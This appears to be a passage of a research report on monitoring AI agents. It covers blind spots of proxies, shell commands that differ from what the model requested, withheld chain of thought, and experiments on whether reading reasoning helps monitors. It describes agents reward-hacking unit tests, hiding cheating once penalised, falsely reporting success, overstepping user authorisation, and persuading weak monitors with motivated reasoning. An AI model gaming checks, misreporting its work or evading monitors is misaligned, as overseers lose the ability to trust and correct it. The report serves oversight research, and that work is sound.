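A proxy learns what a tool did second-hand, from the output that the harness sends back to the model. That output might be a single word such as "done", and the proxy receives none if the run ends before the harness sends another message. The harness may also refuse a call that the proxy allowed. In guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues found that a proxy limited to model traffic checks none of their 15 action paths, although the Safety Router shows that such a proxy can remove some requests in advance.

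Like a tool-level check, a proxy misses what scheduled jobs and background processes do later. It can store the full text of a script the agent writes, but if the script downloads more code, that code may never appear in the model's traffic.

Some harnesses can act without a tool call appearing in the traffic. When Sidik and Rokach tested a harness called DeepAgents with its local shell enabled, commands returned the real contents of a folder on the host machine, although the model had sent no tool call for the router to inspect. They recommend disabling the local shell and adding a sandbox. An agent's code might also bypass the router by calling a model from another provider or one running on the same machine. A firm can block connections to other providers, but that doesn't stop calls to a local model.

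### When the executed command differs from the request

Even when a call runs, the command that reaches the shell may differ from the one in the model's reply. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They use "intended" to refer to what the model's tool call means under the tool's description, not the goal of the model or the user, so they compared the action requested with the action executed.

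A shell command passes through other programs between the harness and the program that runs it, and several of them parse the text again. One may remove quotation marks, cut off a long command or split an argument in two. For example, a command to print the word "test" can lose its quotation marks and instead print a variable named test.

Rerunning recorded commands would have been unsafe, so Yang and colleagues kept the harness's way of launching each command but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received. They compared what it reported with the model's original call, using the receiving program's own parser. Comparing only the text would have raised false alarms, because differently written commands can mean the same thing.

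They applied this method to 47,828 shell calls from 261 work sessions by six developers at one company, all on Windows. Alterations were most likely in calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 of 7,491 such calls (12.0%). Those 902 were about 2.8% of all Bash calls in the sessions. Claude Code altered none on Linux, so the rate shouldn't be applied to agents in general. But each of the ten harnesses that Yang and colleagues measured altered some calls on at least one system.

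Many of the alterations caused no error message. The most common fault in the Bash tool merged pairs of backslashes into single ones, and in 535 of 663 such cases (80.7%) the wrong command ran without a reported error. An investigator with the model's complete traffic would see a correct request followed by an apparently normal result.

When an error did appear, it usually pointed to the wrong cause. Among 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the execution path and 84 to mistakes by the model. The other 36 failed in another program that the command had started. In all 306 execution-path failures, the error message described the problem as an error in the agent's own text.

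They compared several methods on 102 failures that two people had labelled, to find out whether a reader of the transcript could identify the real cause. The path had caused 56 of the failures.

| Method | Path failures correctly identified, of 56 | Other failures wrongly blamed on the path, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole transcript at once | 0 | 0 |
| A language model reads the transcript step by step | 29 | 20 |
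| Software checks what the shell received | 54 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that read the whole transcript at once, attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the agent's model. This result comes from one judging method on a small sample. Qwen2.5-72B is an older model, and a stronger one might find more clues, but it would still have to guess because the transcript doesn't contain the text that the shell received.

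The agent's final message isn't reliable evidence either. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from the alterations they had observed, agents reported success in 665 of 949 failed runs. To find out why an agent deleted the wrong folder, an investigator should therefore check whether the agent requested that deletion and whether the shell received the same command. A tool-level log may not help if the harness writes it before launching the shell, because the command can still change afterward. A record of the arguments the operating system used to start the program could reveal some of these changes.

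The best remedy is to prevent the alteration. Yang and colleagues built a tool that delivers a command in a form that the faulty step does not parse, such as a file, and refuses the call if no safe form exists. When they replayed 173 benchmark failures that involved an altered call, the tool turned 137 into successes without changing the model's requests. Showing the agent what had happened to its command did not significantly improve results on the tasks where they tried it.

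### How much reasoning the providers return

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers and their proxies, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy. The table summarizes the providers' current documentation for requests in which the model reasons.

| Models | Returned by default | Available on request | Full text readable by the customer |
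|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | Summary and encrypted copy | Encrypted copy without the summary | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview, and the Claude 5 models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Empty text field and encrypted copy | Summary | No |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | No readable reasoning | Summary, on models that support it | No |
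| Google's Gemini thinking models | Encrypted signature | Summary, which may be empty | No |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Full text, to whoever runs the model | Not needed | Yes |

OpenAI's interface returns reasoning items that the company describes as opaque. In stateless mode, where OpenAI doesn't store the response, each item includes encrypted reasoning that the customer can send back with the next request. Vercel, which offers a gateway to models from several companies, documents how to request a summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, so such a gateway doesn't give its operator the full text either. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature for every step of reasoning and an optional summary. The guide's Japanese edition, *Gemini が考えています*, explains that developers get only the final output unless they turn summaries on.

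A summary is also an indirect record of the model's reasoning, because Anthropic uses a different model to write it. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas of the original, but customers can't check this against the full text. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work, because several current Claude models might refuse. If a model skips reasoning on a simple task, there is nothing to summarise.

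Summaries can also go missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that summaries they had requested came back empty. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI acknowledged the fault. It was more common in long conversations and when the model made tool calls before its final text, as agents typically do. The same person said that OpenAI had reversed the change responsible, but some developers still reported the problem. A firm that relies on summaries needs to check that they arrive.

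A firm that runs an open-weight model avoids these limits, but it has to save the reasoning when the model produces it. OpenAI tells developers who run gpt-oss to drop earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer and a new turn begins. A log that kept only the latest version of the conversation would lose that reasoning.

### What each party can see

The next table compares three parties when an agent uses a hosted model. In this setup, the deploying firm runs the harness and has put a proxy in front of the model, and the tool owner is an outside company whose tool server the agent calls.

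| Information | Model provider | Deploying firm | Tool owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, and files sent to the model | Everything sent to its own models | Everything that passes through the proxy | Only what the harness includes in a call |
| Tool calls the model requested | Yes | Yes, if they pass through the proxy | Only calls that reach its server |
| Refusals, and plans the agent dropped | Yes | Only if they appear in the returned text | No |
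| Full chain of thought | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a call ran | From results sent back to the model, or directly for tools it hosts | From those results and the harness's own logs | Yes, for its own tool |
| What the call changed | Directly only for tools it hosts | On its own machines, with further monitoring | In its own service |
| Use of a different provider's model | No | Only if the traffic passes through the proxy | No |

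If the firm runs an open-weight model itself, it also has everything in the provider's column. In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers were in the position of the deploying firm. The organisations they attacked could check their own systems for signs of a break-in, and Anthropic could read the requests to Claude, but neither could see the whole sequence of events.

The entries describe what each party can technically observe as the event happens, not what it keeps or has a legal right to read later. This difference matters for encrypted reasoning. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, the customer may hold the only lasting copy of the model's reasoning, in a form that only OpenAI can decrypt, so neither could read it after an incident without the other's help.

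## Does a monitor catch more when it can read the model's reasoning?

Model providers usually withhold the full chain of thought from customers. This matters more for safety if a monitor catches more harmful actions when it can read the reasoning. OpenAI has measured a large benefit from reading the reasoning. But Anthropic removes the agent's own text before a classifier decides whether Claude Code may act, and it found that the classifier did worse when given both that text and the tools' outputs.

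### Cheating on coding tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, published by OpenAI in March 2025) compared two monitors while the company was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model. The agent received a collection of code and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests, small programs that check parts of the code, would pass. Training rewarded it for passing the tests, so it could also earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

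The agent found two cheats that spread to nearly all the training tasks. In one, it exploited a bug to exit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a signal that made the testing software skip tests.

Both monitors used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, with a simple prompt to look for evidence of cheating. The action-only monitor received the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and the chain-of-thought monitor also received the agent's reasoning. To count the cheats each monitor caught, the researchers searched the agent's work for the text patterns of the two known cheats.

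| What the monitor received | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together | Flags that matched one of the two cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Giving the monitor the model's reasoning cut the false-negative rate from 40% to 5%. The action-only monitor caught very few cheats that the other monitor missed. The last column is less informative because the monitors checked for any kind of cheating, while the text search recognised only two kinds. Some of the flags that didn't match may have been correct, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable false-positive rate.

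The text search worked because the evidence was already in the agent's actions. The action-only monitor had the same evidence but often missed it, so in this experiment the reasoning mainly helped the monitor interpret actions it could already inspect. Once OpenAI knew about the two cheats, a fixed rule could have caught both without a language model.

But somebody has to discover a cheat before anyone can write a rule against it. The chain-of-thought monitor flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff noticed them, and the early exits at about the same time as the staff. It also found cheats that worked only on particular tasks, such as recovering the reference solution from a compiled file that nobody had removed, or writing a new version of a software library to override the library's checks. Baker and colleagues had no independent count of these rarer cheats, so they couldn't measure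 how many the monitor missed.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) predicts that reading an agent's reasoning will help monitors more as agents' actions become more complex. A bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code might be very hard to find from the code alone, but much easier to find if the agent had written "Let's hack" beforehand. The prediction depends on agents continuing to write such things, and OpenAI found that they can stop if training penalises them for it.

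### Thirteen evaluations and one score

Two cheats in one training run are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader suite of 13 evaluations with 24 environments. The suite measures how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour. The property may be misconduct, or something harmless such as the method the agent used to solve a problem. The evaluations are of three kinds:

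- An intervention test makes a small change to the agent's situation, such as adding a hint that points to a particular answer. The monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the agent.
- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- An outcome-property test looks for something that researchers can measure in the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict whether it did.

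The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, defines it as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, or one minus the false-negative rate. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is 0.90 and its true-negative rate is 0.80, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would catch all the harmful actions but score zero. One that decided by tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

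Intervention tests have to estimate how often a hint changed the model's answer, because nobody can know whether it caused any particular one. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 30% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with one. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference of 30 percentage points the total effect. Dividing it by 60% suggests that the hint caused at least half of the B answers in the hinted runs, but doesn't show which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for true positives if it reports use of the hint in at least half of the hinted runs that ended in B.

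In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. Agents that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Stronger monitors did better, and extra thinking time improved a monitor's score more when it could read the agent's reasoning. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model adjusts its judgement to please the user.

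OpenAI also tried asking the agent a follow-up question after it had finished, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning about the question than when it saw only the answer. Customers who can't read the reasoning therefore probably can't fully compensate by asking the agent to explain itself.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in two small models that reuse the same layers several times for each word they produce. Monitors that saw only actions scored much lower than monitors that could read the reasoning, but the gap varied by task. On a test of legal judgement, the action-only score for the larger model was above 95% in the ordinary setting.

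### What the suite can and can't measure

Only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor detects misbehaviour. An intervention test measures whether a monitor can work out why an answer changed, which is closer to investigating an incident than to blocking an action. It also puts an action-only monitor at a disadvantage, because if the agent outputs only the letter B, the monitor can't tell whether the hint mattered. Process tests can't measure false alarms, because they count only correct solutions, and every correct solution should have used one of the listed methods. An average across the whole suite may therefore overstate how much the reasoning would help a monitor that decides whether to block actions.

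The intervention tests also lose much of their data. A hint that doesn't change a model's answers gives the monitor nothing to detect, so OpenAI leaves out questions on which the hint had no positive effect. The original study counted any measured effect above zero, but Guan and colleagues later pointed out that about half of useless hints would pass this filter by chance. Their new method runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then uses 60% of the runs to decide whether to include the question and the other 40% to calculate the score.

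The correction changed one of the study's findings. In a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers, the reasoning had seemed to become less informative late in a training run. Under the corrected method, too few questions remained at that stage to report a score.

In 2026, outside researchers reran some of the hint tests on three small open-weight models. On average, 19–24% of questions from AIME (a mathematics competition) survived the filter, as did 16–17% from GPQA (science questions) and 3–5% from MATH (other mathematics problems). OpenAI doesn't report a score when fewer than 10% of questions show an effect, so it wouldn't report the MATH results. Different questions survive for different models, which makes models hard to compare. This matters less when comparing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that doesn't, because both can review the same model's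 work on the same questions.

The coding tests have a different weakness. OpenAI takes a known solution and sets a limit on length or running time so far below it that the task should be impossible. The evaluation then counts an agent that passes every test as cheating. But the researchers who reran the suite found that some of the tasks were possible. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open-weight model, wrote a genuine 93-character solution to a task with a 96-character limit.

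Stricter limits caused another problem. Given a limit of 20 characters, the same model raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working solution. Such changes sometimes come with the model's explanation that the limit must be a typo, and people may disagree about whether that is cheating. In the tests that limited length, the monitor's score varied by about 17 percentage points depending on which of these cases counted. None of this explains the large gap that Baker and colleagues found, because they identified their two cheats by a different method. But it does make the exact scores from the later suite less reliable as estimates of performance in practice.

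### A classifier without the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor used in real work. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped paying attention. Auto mode sends the riskier actions to a classifier instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

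Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search can run immediately, and so can edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision.

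The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to an action. It also removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injections. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent if they appear to contain an attack.

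In the insurance case, the employee's request and the proposed upload would give this classifier enough information to block the upload. But Anthropic acknowledges that removing tool outputs has a drawback. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

Anthropic compared three sets of inputs on a collection of overeager actions, in which the agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user had authorised:

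- With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.
- With user messages added, it missed somewhat more but could recognise permission. Anthropic chose this version.
- With the agent's messages and the tool outputs added as well, detection got worse.

Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to judge and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the result. However, it gives no figures for the comparison, and it added the agent's messages and the tool outputs together, so either could have caused the decline. Anthropic also does not say whether the added messages included the full chain of thought, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading the reasoning.

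The comparison does support giving a monitor the authorised purpose, as the IntentFlow tests did.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It measured false negatives on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the system let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data, the system missed 5.7%.

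In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The command is related to the request, but the user hadn't asked for anything so destructive. Reading the agent's explanation wouldn't necessarily help, since an overeager agent might make the same mistake about what the user wanted.

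The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common harmful actions are. The table assumes, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and that Anthropic's error rates apply. It compares the full system with the first stage alone, which had an 8.5% false-positive rate and a 6.6% false-negative rate.

| Expected result for 10,000 actions | First stage alone | Full system |
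|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions missed, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocked actions that are harmful | 1.1% | 17% |
| g-mean² | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about five out of six blocked actions would be harmless. The first stage alone would block more than 800 additional harmless actions to catch one more harmful one, yet it has a slightly better g-mean². The score weights the two error rates equally and doesn't account for how rare harmful actions are. So a monitor could score high in OpenAI's suite and still be impractical.

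Access to reasoning would raise the share of correct blocks mainly by reducing false alarms. If the full system caught all ten harmful actions at the same false-positive rate, the share would rise only from 17% to 20%. If the false-positive rate halved and the system caught no more harmful actions, the share would rise to about 29%. Preventing one or two more harmful actions might still matter far more than avoiding some false alarms, particularly if those actions could destroy a company's data. But OpenAI's coding experiment doesn't show how access to reasoning affects false alarms, because its text search couldn't confirm which of the other flags were wrong.

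In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent can try another approach and the system involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are much more of a burden when a person has to investigate each one.

The assumed rate of one harmful action in a thousand may also be too high for some uses. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its internal agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts. That is at most one conversation in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. These figures are counts of alerts, not confirmed harm, and they exclude anything the monitor missed. But if one action in 10,000 were harmful, only 2% of the full system's blocks would be correct.

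Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test of auto mode against human reviewers. In the test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who are. Their refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

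Anthropic also improved the classifier without giving it the agent's reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public or a command might discard unsaved changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never had access to. On that hidden set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

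### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Some experimental evidence supports Anthropic's concern that an agent might talk its way past a monitor. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to prefer particular kinds of answers. In one version, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that required the opposite choice.

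As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often and wrote more elaborate justifications for ignoring them. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the model already favours. In one example, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended taking the immediate reward and argued that the user might not need the larger one in a year.

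The monitor was the original Llama model, without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, once seeing only the principles and the answer, and once seeing the reasoning too. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation without the reasoning but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened in all five versions of the experiment. A sincere but biased argument could persuade the monitor just as well as one that misrepresented how the model had reached its decision.

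For a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the reasoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because companies often use small monitors to save time and money. A small monitor could pass difficult cases to a larger one, but it won't do so if the reasoning has led it to conclude that nothing is wrong. Auto mode also starts with a quick check, though its first stage never receives the agent's justifications.

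The experiment shows that reasoning can mislead a monitor, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Howe and Carroll counted verdicts that the reasoning made worse, but that count alone doesn't show whether the monitor became less accurate overall. They ran each experiment once. In four of the five versions, they asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which probably encouraged it to justify a choice it had already made. When they asked it only to follow the principles, it complied more often, but the motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. The tasks required written answers rather than tool calls, and the model could have answered them without reasoning.

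### Admissions and excuses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can both be right because the agents' text contained different kinds of evidence. The agent that cheated on coding tests often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a monitor that read the plan could check the code for that cheat. An overeager agent has no such plan to write down. Anthropic treats overeagerness as one of several causes of dangerous actions and notes that it looks like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. The agent's text is then likely to justify the action, and a monitor that accepts the justification will miss the problem.

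The monitors also had different tasks. OpenAI's monitor had to catch cheating by judging whether a long series of code changes really did the job, which can be hard to tell from the changes alone. Auto mode's classifier usually recognised a dangerous command without help. It was harder to determine whether the user had authorised it, and the best evidence for that was in the user's messages.

The strength of the monitor explains part of the difference. Howe and Carroll's small monitor was much easier to mislead than their larger one. But strength can't explain all of it, since GPT-4o benefited from reading the reasoning in OpenAI's experiment, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it in Anthropic's. OpenAI's monitors also reviewed the agent's whole run, while auto mode has to decide about each action before it happens, often without the later steps that might reveal the action's purpose.

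Neither company's comparison was a direct test, which would use the same monitor on one set of agent runs that included both open cheating and overeager actions. Researchers would first give the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then add the full chain of thought, measuring both error rates each time.

Until someone runs such a test, a cautious design would use the agent's reasoning only to flag more actions, never to allow blocked ones. A classifier like auto mode's would decide, without reading the agent's text, whether to block each action. A second monitor would read the reasoning and could flag actions the classifier had allowed. A persuasive excuse could then fool the second monitor, but it couldn't get a blocked action through. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary for a similar reason, since each can catch misconduct the other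 would miss.

The second monitor would add false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, the 40 false alarms in the example could rise to as many as 80. Customers of a hosted model would usually have to run this monitor on summaries of the model's reasoning, and none of these experiments measured how much a summary helps a monitor.

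## Is stated reasoning good evidence of what the model is trying to do?

An agent's reasoning can help a monitor catch cheating even if it is a poor account of why the agent cheated. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer or action, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour. In the insurance case, nobody asked for verification, so the model's remark that the file needs it helps a monitor notice the upload. But the remark explains why the model uploaded the file only if it is faithful.

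A chain of thought can be faithful or monitorable without being both. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning in their coding experiment captured everything behind the agent's choices, yet it helped their monitor catch 95% of instances of the two known cheats. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

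### The hint experiment

Researchers can't read a model's decision process directly and compare it with the text. They can, however, plant a cause and check whether the text reports it. Young did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some on general academic subjects and some on graduate-level science, without any hint.
2. Young picked a wrong option for each question at random and asked the question again with a hint pointing to it. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the entry in an answer key, the answer an automated grader expected, or information from unauthorised access to a database. A sixth kind added no text and simply moved the wrong option to the top of the list.
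3. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five written hints.
4. For each of those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

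In a second method, Young counted the hint as acknowledged if the reasoning contained certain keywords, such as a reference to a professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods' results differ most for hints that apply social pressure.

| Hint | Sonnet judged that the answer depended on it | Keywords, then the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
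| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why mentioning a hint doesn't prove faithfulness. A model might write that the professor favours B, work through the chemistry, and report that it also gives B. The keyword search would count that as an acknowledgement, but the text presents the answer as the result of independent work even though the model chose a different option without the hint.

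Sonnet's stricter test doesn't prove faithfulness either, because Sonnet also read only the text. It could judge whether the written argument relied on the hint, but not how much the hint had influenced the model. In some of the 10,276 cases, the hint may not have influenced the model at all. Young ran each question once with each hint, and a model that was about equally likely to give either of two answers might have switched after any change to the prompt. Running each question many times with and without the hint, as OpenAI's monitorability suite does, reduces this problem.

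The overall rates also depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests the rate was higher because Young's hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated. None of these figures can serve as a general measure of how often models tell the truth about themselves.

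The differences between hints are more useful for designing a monitor. The models usually acknowledged when an answer came from breaking a rule, and were least likely to acknowledge deferring to a professor or to their own supposed earlier answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning may therefore detect the use of an improperly obtained answer more easily than sycophancy. This fits the very low score that OpenAI found on Scruples, its test of reasoning about sycophancy.

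Young also searched the final answers for the same kind of keywords. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation may be enough. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short reply has no room to discuss the hint. Either way, a customer who receives only the final answer would miss most of the evidence.

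### When a task needs written reasoning

The main argument for trusting a model's stated reasoning is that the reasoning helps produce the action. Companies train reasoning models with a reward that depends on the final answer, so training favours whatever reasoning makes a rewarded answer more likely. Useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary language because the model first learned from human writing. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes that it will try to skip some of the tests. With those words in its context, the agent is more likely to skip the tests than to write a genuine fix.

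*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that developers reward and penalise outputs directly, but usually shape the chain of thought only through its effect on the answer. The chain of thought may therefore still contain an intention to misbehave that the model has learned in training not to show in its outputs.

The case for treating stated reasoning as evidence of what a model is trying to do is strongest for hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it wrote about something else, it would lose the results it needed.

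OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a software task together with a secret mathematical problem that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to solve. Whenever Astra solved one of these problems, a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the extra work. Sol also never solved one without the monitor noticing.

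OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning in ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary posted on the website LessWrong, calls that claim unjustified. The test shows that hiding reasoning is difficult on this kind of problem, but a model that fails under one set of instructions might succeed under another.

A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to do an easy task, such as uploading a customer's file with a single tool call. The range of tasks that models can do this way is also growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes and Astra had one of 30.9 minutes, meaning roughly that each model solved half of the problems that take a person that long. UK AISI cautions that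 Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The test also doesn't measure whether Astra can plan a long piece of sabotage without writing anything down.

Developers can make a model rely more on written reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 monitorability study trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation and is slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

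A change in a model's design could instead make its reasoning harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses Astra's reported looped design, which reuses the same layers. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until people could no longer read their models' reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

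### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Since a monitor can find bad plans in a model's stated reasoning, a developer might try penalising the model for writing them. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model than the one in their main experiment. The agent was able to edit the unit tests, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test with the agent's edits in place but failed at least one after they reversed those edits.

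With ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more often, but it stated its plans so openly that GPT-4o, monitoring only the chain of thought, eventually caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. After a small amount of this training, the agent was more capable and cheated no more than before. After more training, it wrote harmless-looking reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

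The penalty applied to what the agent wrote, so the agent could avoid it either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. The monitor's score would improve either way, so a developer who watched only that score could mistake hidden cheating for better behaviour. Baker and colleagues also warn of a weaker form of the same pressure. If developers fix only the loopholes that the monitor finds, training may gradually favour cheats that it can't find, although the researchers had seen no evidence of this.

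Training seems to do less damage when it doesn't grade the reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 study followed two of its frontier training runs and found no material loss of monitorability, and an increase in the early steps. The company cautioned that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might have a different effect. It also noted that training could still affect the reasoning without grading it, because a length limit rewards a model for writing less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in a low reward.

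Keeping the reasoning out of the reward has proved difficult. Companies use language models as graders, which read a record of the model's work and produce a score that affects its reward. OpenAI aims not to let graders score the chain of thought, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes several incidents in which they did, affecting models including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

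Anthropic has had the same problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone using these models' reasoning as evidence would therefore want to know how Anthropic trained them, as well as how they score on a monitorability test.

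OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was fairly confident Astra had faced no significant direct pressure from grading of its chain of thought. If that is right, Astra's monitorability declined for some other reason.

### Can a model control what it writes?

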